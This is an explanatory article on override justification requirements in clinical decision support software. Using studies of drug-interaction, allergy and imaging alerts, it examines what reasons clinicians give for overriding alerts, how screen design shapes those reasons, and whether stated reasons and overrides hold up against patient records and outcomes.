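# Override Justification Requirements and What They Show About Human Disagreement with Automation

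## What an override justification requirement is

An override justification requirement is a rule or software prompt that asks a person for a reason when they act against an automated system. Examples include a doctor prescribing a drug despite a warning, a judge departing from a computed risk score, or an operator restarting a machine that a safety device has stopped. Most of the research comes from hospitals and clinics, where ordering software issues millions of warnings and records how users respond. Organisations usually adopt these requirements to improve decisions at the moment of the override and to create a record they can learn from. How well a requirement achieves either aim depends on details of its design, which are easiest to see in a single prescription.

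### A prescription, click by click

Many doctors at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals enter their orders in a program called the Computerized Patient Record System. One of these doctors might want to prescribe the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole for an infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the patient may bleed. They say the doctor could reasonably either choose another antibiotic or keep this one, lower the warfarin dose and test the blood more often. A warning about the two drugs can therefore be correct even when the doctor's order is sound.

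WorldVistA's *Order Checking*, a help page for an open-source edition of the VA program, says the software checks an order against its rules when the doctor opens the order form, clicks to accept the order, and moves to sign it. WorldVistA's *Local Order Checking* describes what appears on the screen. After the doctor clicks "Accept", a window lists the possible problems. If the doctor goes on to sign, a second window shows each affected order with its warnings beneath it, the most serious first. High-danger warnings are in blue, and a line in red type marks those that require a reason. The doctor can cancel an order using the check box beside it. To keep the antibiotic, the doctor must enter a reason before signing. The software then sends the reason with the order so that pharmacy staff can read it.

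A local setting determines whether the doctor has to give a reason. The pharmacy software classes a drug interaction as critical or significant, and each hospital assigns a danger level to each class. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Computerized Patient Record System (CPRS) Setup Guide* (2025), critical interactions are preset to "high" and significant ones to "moderate", and only high-danger warnings require a reason. An administrator can change these levels in a few keystrokes. The guide's example lowers the warning about duplicate drug therapy from high to moderate, so the doctor no longer has to give a reason for overriding it.

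Systems differ in what they store about a user's response. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a standard format, *CDSHooks Feedback*, for software that reports responses back to the service behind a recommendation. Each entry identifies the message, gives the time, and records the outcome as "accepted" or "overridden". An override may also include a reason picked from a list, a typed comment, or both. The format has no standard field for the name of the person who decided, and no outcome for a message that nobody read.

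### The terms

The warning about warfarin is an *alert*, a message from software that an intended action may be wrong. The doctor who signs anyway makes an *override*, a decision to go against what an automated system advises or enforces. The *justification requirement* is the rule or screen that calls for a reason, before or after the override. The user may pick a *coded reason* from a list or type a *free-text reason* in their own words. The *override log* is the record of overrides, including any reasons, times and identities stored with them.

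An alert that the user can bypass is a *soft stop*. A *hard stop* blocks the action until the user meets a condition or another person approves. An alert that requires a reason is close to a hard stop, since the order cannot go forward while the field is empty. But if the field accepts any text, the alert is still a soft stop in practice, and users find this out. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found entries such as "CCCC" in two Saudi hospitals. A stock or meaningless entry made to get past the reason field is *boilerplate*. So is a reasonable-sounding phrase that the user chose only because it was first in the list.

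An *accountable justification* is meant to make boilerplate embarrassing. The doctor types a free-text reason, and the software places it where colleagues will see it. If the doctor leaves the field blank, a notice appears there instead. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, studied three pilots in Chicago clinics where the notice began "No justification was given" and went into the report of the patient's visit.

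An *interlock*, a device that physically or electronically prevents an unsafe action or machine state, is a stronger barrier than a message. One example is a hospital ward's drug cabinet that stays locked until a pharmacist has checked the prescription. These cabinets let a nurse take out a drug before the check by using a function that hospitals call "override". It is also a *bypass*, which means disabling or defeating an interlock, with or without permission. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports concern about nurses using the function when nothing is urgent.

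Three more terms concern the quality of the decision. An *appropriate override* is one that expert reviewers, using the full record, judge to have been right. They would probably approve of the override if the doctor who prescribed the antibiotic had also cut the warfarin dose and arranged a blood test. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts, caused by their number and frequent irrelevance. At the ten US sites that Wright and colleagues examined, users overrode 91% of some 3.1 million interaction alerts in one year. *Automation bias* is the opposite failing, a tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A doctor would show it by cancelling the antibiotic because of the alert, despite having a note open on the screen saying that the patient stopped taking warfarin last month.

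### Six design choices

Reason fields differ in six respects, the most obvious being whether the reason is optional or required. Two of the ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues required a reason for every interaction alert. At the other eight, users gave reasons for 8% to 82% of their overrides. In the VA program, whether a reason is required depends on the danger level. Accountable justification falls between optional and required because doctors may leave the field empty, but colleagues will see if they do.

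The second choice is between coded and free-text reasons. Coded lists at the ten sites had between three and a hundred options. Many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert, so a doctor overriding a drug interaction alert could select "Patient is NOT Pregnant". Free text can capture the particulars of a case, but it is much harder to count. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free-text reasons because in earlier work they had found that these contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

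The third difference between requirements is when the person must give a reason. The VA program requires it before the order goes out, when it can still affect what the person does. A rule can also let the person act first and explain later, which suits work where delay does harm. Having to explain afterwards can change the decision only if the person expected it.

Systems also differ in who reads the override reasons, which may be nobody, colleagues, or a supervisor. Other users often cannot see the reasons, and Wright and colleagues note that they rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. The VA program sends them to the pharmacy and offers each facility a report for reviewing them. In one of the Chicago pilots, the doctor could also include the text in the patient's summary.

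The fifth choice, which gets less attention, is whether to require reasons only for disagreement or for agreement too. All the systems described so far require them only for disagreement, and the HL7 format has a place to record a reason for an override but not for an acceptance. The doctor who cancels the antibiotic does not have to give a reason, even if the cancellation leaves an infection untreated.

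Last, a system that asks for a reason may let the order go ahead as soon as the field contains something, or it may block the order until a second person approves it. Wright and colleagues report that hard stops are rare in practice, even for severe interactions.

### What the reason is for

According to Wright and colleagues, there is little research on why override reasons are collected. They list four common purposes, and the VA's review report suggests a fifth.

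One purpose of requiring a justification is to make the doctor reconsider. Brown and colleagues compare the justification field to a speed bump because it slows the doctor down, invites second thoughts, and makes the order feel like a departure from normal practice. If colleagues can read the answer, the doctor's reputation is also at stake. For this purpose, the effort of answering matters more than what the doctor writes, and the best outcome is that the doctor cancels the order without writing anything.

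The second purpose is to inform the next person in the process. A US government research summary, *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, describes the reason as a way to assure the receiving pharmacist that the doctor has considered the interaction. It may save the pharmacist a telephone call. The third purpose is legal. If the patient comes to harm or sues, an entry made at the time shows that the doctor knew of the danger and why they went ahead. The fourth is audit, in which managers look for people or departments whose overrides need attention. The fifth is to improve the system, because the people who maintain the alerts can see which ones users reject and why.

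These purposes require different text. The pharmacist needs details about this patient, such as "warfarin halved, blood test Thursday". The person who maintains the alert rules needs a short code that means the same thing in every entry. A doctor worried about a lawsuit has a strong incentive to sound careful, and one who expects an audit is unlikely to write "did not read it", even though that would be the most useful entry for the maintainer.

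Even the wording of a coded list involves compromise. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a research scheme of 28 kinds of reason into phrases for a screen. The research categories proved too long and abstract. The experts they interviewed wanted phrases that were short, specific and unambiguous, and also respectful, because patients increasingly read their own records. A category about patients who do not want to change their behaviour became "Patient prefers current plan". The paper proposes giving the 28 categories permanent codes and letting each hospital choose its own wording for them. This would allow local detail while keeping hospitals comparable, though it would not make anyone more candid about their reasons.

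A reason field can also look like a message or an instruction without sending or ordering anything. Among the coded reasons that Wright and colleagues collected, the most heavily used group was promises to monitor the patient or take precautions. Only one site had linked any such promise to an order for a test, and only for a few interactions. Elsewhere the software just recorded the promise, and the doctor had to remember to carry it out. Other doctors chose "defer to pharmacist", which did not necessarily send anything to a pharmacist. The study has no data on whether the reasons served any of their purposes.

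### Five causes of disagreement

Suppose the log contains a single line: interaction alert, overridden, "benefit outweighs risk". At least five different events could have produced it.

The alert may be wrong, for example because the medication list is out of date and the patient no longer takes warfarin, or because the rule has a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for clinicians admitting patients to hospital but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened a record.

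The person may be wrong. The doctor remembers the interaction as trivial when it is not, or underestimates how easily this patient bleeds.

The person may know something that the software has no data on. For example, the patient may have taken the same two drugs together last year at another hospital without harm. The rule works as its designers intended, but the record lacks the fact that matters. Wright and colleagues point out that earlier tolerance of a drug is often hard to find electronically for this reason.

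The doctor and the rule may serve different aims. The rule exists to prevent drug interactions, while the doctor must also consider the infection, the cost and what the patient wants. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), which covers patient-centered clinical decision support (PC CDS), gives the example of diabetes-prevention advice for a terminally ill patient, which may be medically accurate but irrelevant to that patient's care.

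An override can also happen because the person did not read the message. A doctor with alert fatigue dismisses the window by habit and, if the software requires a reason, picks whichever one is easiest to select. The log then records that choice as if it were a considered judgement.

The remedies differ. A faulty rule needs to be fixed, a mistaken doctor needs better information, and missing facts need to be added to the record. Unread alerts are mainly a reason to send fewer, and a conflict of aims may need no remedy.

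The reasons people give do not correspond neatly to these causes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode in 59.6% of 1,243 firings. In their typed comments, some users wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and others disagreed with the advice. Some left the matter to another doctor, which suggests that the alert was right about the patient but interrupted the wrong person. Boxwala and colleagues therefore limit their 2024 scheme to the reasons that people state. For example, a doctor may report that a patient cannot take a recommended drug, but a separate investigation may be needed to discover that the software missed this because the patient's record was incomplete.

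## What people write when a reason is demanded

Reason fields collect a lot of text that later readers cannot use. Suppose the doctor treating the patient on warfarin has to explain the antibiotic order before signing it. The doctor might press the space bar or type random letters. Or the doctor might enter a stock phrase, such as "benefit outweighs risk", that would fit almost any order. A more conscientious doctor might write "bladder infection", which is true and about this patient, but the pharmacist could not learn from it what anyone is doing about the risk of bleeding. Researchers have found many entries of all three kinds, in proportions that vary with the design of the screen.

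### Blanks and keystrokes

Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six VA medical centres in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. Most of the data cover the year from July 2003, when the VA program had no list of reasons. Doctors had to type a reason when they overrode a critical interaction, but they usually had no field for one when the interaction was classed as "significant".

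Nevertheless, the researchers classed 53% of the overrides of critical alerts as "no reason provided", their label for an empty field. They think the program probably accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as a response, so a doctor could meet the requirement with one keystroke and send the pharmacist a blank.

Two members of the team also rated whether each reason would help a pharmacist judge the danger to the patient. A useful reason had to show that the doctor knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the harm. Only 20% of the critical overrides met this standard, or about 43% excluding blanks. The raters saw only the text of the reasons, not the medical records, and usefulness was hard to judge. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.42 in the first round and 0.86 overall.

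Some of the article's figures conflict. Its conclusion states that doctors gave reasons 53% of the time, but its results section reports that they left 53% of the fields blank. The results figure is consistent with the usefulness ratings, since 43% of the remaining 47% is 20%. The article also reports that 72% of all overrides concerned critical interactions and that 84% of all overrides had no reason. Since 53% of critical overrides and 96% of significant ones were blank, the total could be 84% only if about 28% of overrides were critical.

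The reasons recorded for 4% of significant overrides may also be misleading. When a doctor set off several alerts in one session and at least one was critical, the program asked for a single comment and stored it with every alert. A pharmacist could therefore find a sensible explanation beside a drug pair the doctor wasn't writing about.

Grizzle and colleagues had no data on individual prescribers, so they could only guess why so many doctors entered nothing. Doctors may have assumed that the pharmacist could open the patient's record. They may have seen the alert as a private aid to their own thinking. Or they may have considered most alerts trivial, with some justification. The program matched drugs by generic name and ignored their form, so it warned about interactions between pills and skin creams.

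When a program refuses blanks, people may just type random letters. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text. Doctors typed something for 13,461 overrides, or 0.3% of the total. Of these entries, 9,158 (68%) were a single letter, a repeated letter, or a string such as "Gjgfh".

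Many of the legible entries only cited someone's authority, as in "allowed by doctor". A few were much better. One explained that the patient was struggling because refills were due at different times, so the clinic had supplied all the prescriptions that day. This makes clear why a duplicate-drug warning appeared and why the doctor went ahead.

Meaningless keystrokes are easy to recognize, so an analyst can count them and set them aside, and a programmer can make the field reject the most common ones. Neither can do the same with a stock phrase, because a doctor who means it enters the same text as one who doesn't.

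### Stock phrases

The Riyadh hospitals recorded 4,231,743 overrides between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43% of them, which repeats what the log already shows. Another 38% were entered as "No Overridden Reason Selected", an option on the menu, so here too doctors could meet the requirement without giving a reason. Together, these two entries account for 81% of the overrides. Most of the other options, such as "Physician Addressed" and "Consulted Physician, OK Received", also recorded who had dealt with the alert but not why. A doctor with a good clinical reason could record it only in the free-text box.

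Even the options with some content were sometimes inaccurate. Doctors chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts in the whole period, so at least 19,510 of those choices must have been for alerts about something else, such as a duplicate drug or a dose.

The number of alerts may explain much of this. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, and four-fifths of all alerts concerned duplicates. As Alsaidan and colleagues explain, a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose could set off several duplicate alerts with one prescription. Few people would write a separate explanation for each alert.

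Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found a similar mismatch between alerts and override reasons in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from Alabama of 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large teaching hospital saw during 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Their most common reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts were about allergies, not interactions. The second most common, at 29%, was "Chart Review: No action". Wright and colleagues had earlier grouped that phrase with reasons that apply when nobody is ordering a drug, but these alerts interrupted prescribers who were placing orders.

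The hospital's records often contained a better reason for overriding the alert. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. None of the nine reasons that Masud and colleagues list covers previous use of the drug. Physicians told them informally that false alarms were so common that they could anticipate them and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The researchers did not count how often this happened, so it is unknown how much of the 43% was habit.

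Wright and colleagues' study of ten US sites gives a minimum figure for how often users choose an inaccurate reason. The sites' menus contained 177 different coded reasons, 89 of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. Users chose one of these 89 for 84,911 interaction alerts, about 4% of the overrides that carried any reason. The true share of careless choices is probably higher, because a random click can also land on a plausible reason. When the reason is "will monitor", only the patient's record can show whether anyone monitored the patient.

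Menus usually include "other" for reasons that aren't listed, but it too can be used to avoid giving a reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors chose "other" for 98 of them and explained what they meant in only 18. In six of those, they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug.

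### True notes that explain too little

At the VA centres, one of the most common reasons doctors typed was that the patient was already taking the combination. A pharmacist also needs to know whether the patient took the two drugs without harm. About half of these entries stated that the patient had tolerated the combination or had no problems. The raters counted the others as not useful, since the pharmacist would still have to contact the doctor. Counting all of these entries as useful would have raised the share of useful entries among all overrides, critical and significant together, to only 7.7%.

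Brown and colleagues collected entries in Chicago that the writers' own colleagues could read, which should encourage careful writing. The three pilots of accountable justification ran from January to November 2019. The alerts concerned opioids, high-risk drug use in older patients, and tests that guidelines advise against, such as prostate cancer screening in men of 76 or over.

Doctors typed a justification in 64% of the encounters. In the rest, they left the field blank, so the notice appeared instead. They answered 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of those about high-risk drug use and 21% of those about tests. The 560 justifications, by 50 clinicians, averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of "has tried 4 other therapies", one of the examples the paper quotes. The shortest had two characters and the longest 224.

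Most of the entries named a diagnosis or symptom, gave some context for the decision, or mentioned a conversation with the patient. The detail varied widely within each group. One doctor justified a urine test with just "edema". Another justified a prostate test by recording the patient's bone pain, his refusal to have an earlier raised result investigated, and the need to rule out cancer that had spread. Notes on conversations ranged from descriptions of a long discussion of risks to the word "discussed". Stock phrases also appeared, most often some version of "benefits outweigh risk". The paper has no category for random keystrokes, but its catch-all category includes entries with too little detail to classify.

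Three physicians then scored every justification for clinical appropriateness on a nine-point scale. They had to discuss 70% of the entries before settling on a category, and they placed 65% in the uncertain range. Brown and colleagues consider the result unsurprising because the raters saw only the justification, without the rest of the visit report. The result therefore does not mean that 65% of the decisions were doubtful.

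A colleague who sees the justification "shingles" beside an opioid prescription may need nothing more, because the visit notes are on the same screen. But a manager who exports a thousand justifications to a spreadsheet has only that word. Asking doctors to write more would help the manager, but doctors would use time with the patient to copy facts already in the notes. Linking each justification to the visit would give the manager the same facts without the extra typing.

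### How the form of the question shapes the answer

If doctors had settled reasons in mind and merely reported them, a menu and a text box would produce much the same results. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) tested this with a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without researchers assigning people to groups. Two hospital prescribing systems used an identical database of drug interactions, but one offered a list of coded reasons and the other a free-text field. The study used a year of data, 15,636 alerts, and was limited to alerts that both sites issued and that doctors had to acknowledge.

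The reasons entered at the coded site matched those at the free-text site in only 46% of cases. Doctors who could type freely gave many reasons that were not on the other site's list, and often objected that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. But the free-text entries were full of spelling mistakes and included 209 different ways of writing "will monitor as recommended".

The two sites had different doctors and patients, so the form of the question may not explain all of the mismatch. But part of the effect does not depend on who the doctors were, because a list with no entry for an objection keeps that objection out of the coded log, however many doctors hold it. An analyst who sees only the coded log could mistake the missing objection for agreement.

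*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows the same thing within a single system, using a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 742 times. In 661 cases, or 89%, the coded reason was a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. In the remaining 81, users chose "other". In typed comments, users raised matters that had no code, such as disagreement with the advice or disruption to the visit. A summary of the coded reasons would suggest that nearly everyone who overrode the alert intended to follow it up, but users had few other reasons to choose from.

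*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examines coded override reasons from a 326-bed hospital in Medina, where doctors overrode 6,551 interaction alerts in 2020. In 33% of cases the doctors said they would monitor the patient, in 27% that they would adjust the dose, and in 26% that the patient had already tolerated the combination. In another 13% they selected no reason. The paper concludes that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58% of the alerts.

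That conclusion assumes that the options doctors chose from the menu were their actual reasons. The only other specific reason in the published table is the lack of a reasonable alternative, which doctors chose 13 times. They typed their own reason in 45 cases. In Riyadh, where the menu was mostly about who had approved the override, hardly any of the recorded reasons concern monitoring or doses. The alerts also differed, since most of those in Riyadh were about duplicates, but Riyadh doctors who intended to monitor a patient had no code to record it.

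The same phrases turn up in many countries and kinds of clinic. The three leading reasons in Medina were also the three leading specific reasons in the primary-care study by Slight and colleagues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found promises to monitor, promises to adjust the dose and previous tolerance among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. Doctors in different places may think alike, or hospitals and software companies may borrow one another's lists. The 209 spellings give the first explanation some support, because doctors with an empty text box also wrote that they would monitor. The objections they typed in the same box suggest that the lists leave out a good deal.

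The menu of reasons still influences the results when many sites are pooled. According to Wright and colleagues, three categories covered 78% of the overrides with a recorded reason: the user would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. But no category appeared on every site's menu, and half of the sites did not offer a promise to monitor. One of the ten sites also supplied 1,335,764 of the 2,010,806 reasons, about two-thirds, because it had by far the most alerts and required a reason for every one. The 78% therefore largely reflects that site and its sixteen options.

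Wright and colleagues recommend short lists of reasons that fit the particular drug pair, because people faced with a long list may pick at random or skip the question. Their figures only partly support keeping lists short. Users at the site with a hundred options gave a reason for only about 12% of overrides, but the rates at the two sites with three options each were 82% and 8%. The study did not record how the options looked on the screen or whether users had to scroll, so it cannot explain the difference. The figures also measure only how often people answered, and a short list may get more answers without making them more accurate.

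Boxwala and colleagues propose a compromise between a fixed list of reasons and a free-text box. Some of their sample reasons are codes with a blank to fill in, such as "Contraindication:" followed by a space for the drug, procedure or allergy. This would let analysts count how often each code is used and still give pharmacists the details. They recommend trying the scheme in several health systems, which would show whether busy doctors fill in the blank with useful information.

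Another possibility is to let people type freely and have software organise what they write. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used generative AI to summarise a year of comments on alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and examined whether the summaries could help improve the alerts. A language model can recognise that 209 differently worded promises mean the same thing, which removes one of the main objections to free text, but it cannot supply a reason that the doctor never typed.

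Software could also draft the reason for the doctor to approve. There seems to be no published study of override reasons written this way, so their effect is unknown. A draft based on the patient's record could include the dose change and the date of the blood test, which pharmacists seldom find in the reason field now. But a doctor could approve the draft as automatically as some now choose the default option, and it would not show the usual signs of inattention, such as blanks, stray letters and two-word notes.

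## Whether the stated reasons are true and the overrides right

A true reason doesn't make an override right, and a false one doesn't make it wrong. Suppose the doctor who keeps the antibiotic selects "will monitor", halves the warfarin dose, and then forgets to order the blood test. A reviewer might still approve of the prescription, even though the doctor didn't monitor the patient as promised. Another doctor might truthfully select "patient has already tolerated combination" for a patient whose kidneys have since begun to fail, which may make the combination unsafe. Researchers can check a reason by looking in the patient's record for what the doctor reported or promised, but to judge an override they need either a standard for what the doctor should have done or a measure of what happened afterwards.

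### Checking reasons against the record

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked both, using drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee had already removed many unhelpful alerts, and life-threatening combinations triggered a hard stop. The study covered the next level down, alerts for interactions likely to cause serious injury. Prescribers could override these by choosing a reason, and they overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts.

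The researchers selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had seen at least 20 alerts, then randomly drew eight overrides from each, for a total of 496. The results therefore describe frequent overriders, who may be more careless than their colleagues.

A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, mainly because of the risks of the drug combinations. In 45 cases the combination could make the patient's blood pressure fall sharply, in 34 it could cause serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin, a brain chemical), and in 26 it could harm the heart. The researchers did not look for actual injuries.

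A pharmacist then read the patients' records for the other 338 overrides to see whether the prescribers did what they said they would. A promise to monitor counted as kept if someone ordered the right test in time. The limit was three weeks for the clotting test for patients on warfarin, two weeks for the heart drug digoxin, and three days for methotrexate. Prescribers kept 43 of 121 promises to monitor (35.5%) and 21 of 35 promises to adjust the dose (60%).

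Claims about the past were more reliable. The pharmacist accepted "patient has already tolerated combination" if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose), and 63 of 78 claims passed this test. The test shows that the patient had taken the drugs together long enough to react, but not that the patient had no reaction. The paper's abstract cites all 78 claims as lacking evidence, although only 15 did.

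The broken promises are not necessarily lies. A doctor may have intended to order the test and forgotten, or the patient may have had it at a clinic outside the hospitals' network. But forgetting is harder to excuse here than at the sites Wright and colleagues studied, because this software let prescribers order follow-up tests while overriding the alert.

Follow-through also varied by job. Staff physicians carried out the stated action in 67 of 143 cases (47%), nurses in 49 of 59 (83%), and medical assistants in 33 of 34 (97%). These figures are not adjusted for the drugs or reasons involved, and they cover only five medical assistants, so they are weak evidence of which staff are more likely to do what they said they would.

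Prescribers chose "other" without explanation 80 times, and in 70 of those cases the notes contained a possible reason. In 47, the patient had previously received both drugs. Finding some possible reason is easier than confirming a particular one, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for monitoring. Still, it shows that a missing explanation is poor evidence that the prescriber decided without thinking.

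A reason that criticises the alert can also be checked. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined one such reason, "Inaccurate warning", in the intensive care units of a large US teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 26,501 alerts in five months and chose this reason for 268 of them. Only 22 of the 493 prescribers who overrode alerts used it, and even the most frequent user chose it for only 39% of their own overrides, so it doesn't seem to have been anyone's default choice.

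Two reviewers examined the 93 cases that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and judged 61 of the overrides appropriate. The prescribers were right in 40 of the 48 allergy cases, often because the patient had since taken the drug safely. In one case, the software flagged salt water because the allergy entry was for a different drug dissolved in it. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the others could trigger the same alert again.

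Reviewers judged all 15 overrides of interaction warnings inappropriate. They counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm described in the warning, however rare. Under that rule, an override would always be inappropriate if the doctor called the warning inaccurate because the risk was tiny.

### How reviewers judge an override

Most studies of medication alerts use a similar procedure to decide whether an override was right. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses first agree on criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and their own experience, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. Reviewers, often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to patients' records and discuss any disagreements. They usually agree closely, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97.

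The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranges from 29.4% to 100% across these studies. Much of the variation comes from the type of alert. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, for example, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across these and other types of alert. They approved 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those that suggested one because of poor kidney function.

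These percentages reflect the quality of the alerts as well as the prescribers' judgement. In six intensive care units in Boston, reviewers approved of 87.5% of kidney alert overrides. About half of those alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium. The researchers considered these electrolyte alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital's older, home-built software had not issued them. By contrast, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode allergy alerts inappropriately more often than any other type, although US prescribers usually override allergy alerts correctly.

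When most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor can make appropriate overrides without reading them, so a high rate of appropriate overrides is compatible with alert fatigue. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 emergency department alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. But a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right about 93% of the time.

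Some published figures are also less reliable than they look. The 2020 review reports that between 0% and 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate, but the 0% comes from the 15 overrides labelled "Inaccurate warning", and the review's table has no figure above 84%. The review also gives two override rates for the Harvard primary-care study, 60% in that table and 53.4% in another. The 60% is correct. In the original paper, 53.4% is the share of sampled overrides that involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

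A high kappa shows that the two reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but not that they were right. If the criteria are too strict, the reviewers will agree on the wrong answer, as they may have done with the interactions that carried only a remote risk.

Reviewers also see only what someone wrote down. A doctor may have asked the patient about an earlier reaction, or known that a colleague was watching the heart monitor, without recording either. Such knowledge is one of the main reasons to allow overrides, and a reviewer who can't see it will tend to mark good decisions as bad.

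The stated reason can also influence whether an override is judged appropriate. In the Harvard study, 97 of the 218 overrides with a promise to monitor failed the panel's first screening, as did 49 of the 84 with a promise to adjust the dose. All 78 overrides with a claim that the patient had tolerated the combination passed, apparently because the researchers sent those cases straight to the record review. A prescriber who chose that reason carelessly could therefore have had the override classed as appropriate, even if the pharmacist later found the claim unsupported.

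### Harm and test results

Evidence on patient outcomes avoids some of these problems. Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for injuries caused by the drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the six Boston intensive care units, where researchers followed 2,448 overrides between July 2016 and April 2017. Reviewers judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, searched the records of the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug and found 56 possible or definite adverse events. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

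That difference suggests the reviewers' criteria pick out dangerous decisions, but it probably overstates how well. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. The criteria for an appropriate override included the patient's QTc before treatment. The researchers counted any later reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, even if the patient felt nothing. Patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely both to have an override marked inappropriate and to have a reading that counted as harm. The statistical model adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, but not for the starting QTc.

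The link between the drugs and the harm was often uncertain too. Only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. In the one life-threatening case, the patient's QTc was already 535 milliseconds on admission. The patient received several drugs that may have contributed to a cardiac arrest, and died a few days later.

Serious harm after an override is rare enough that small studies can miss it. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an earlier review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care that identified only seven adverse drug events. These were again more likely when the override was wrong. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse drug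 events in 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should never take together. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Medical scans show sooner whether an override was right, because they either find the suspected disease or don't. According to Medical Xpress' *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017), Zihao Yan and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed 2,993 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The ordering software used the Wells score, which estimates how likely a clot is from the patient's symptoms and history. If the score was 4 or less, the software advised a D-dimer blood test first, since a normal result makes a clot very unlikely in these patients. Doctors scanned 563 low-scoring patients without the blood test and another 26 despite a normal result. Scans found clots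 in 4.2% of cases where doctors overrode the advice and 11.2% of cases where they followed it.

The comparison favours the software partly because all of the overrides involved patients with low scores, while the other scans included patients with high scores, who are more likely to have clots. The lower yield among the overrides confirms that the score sorts patients by risk, but it doesn't show whether the doctors chose well among the low-scoring patients. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors followed the advice.

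The gap was smaller in a later study of hospital inpatients at Mass General Brigham. Scans found clots in 18.3% of cases when doctors followed the advice and 14.2% when they overrode it, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA*, which covers the same research, notes that the yield of these scans can be as low as 3.8%. The doctors who overrode the advice found clots at well above that rate.

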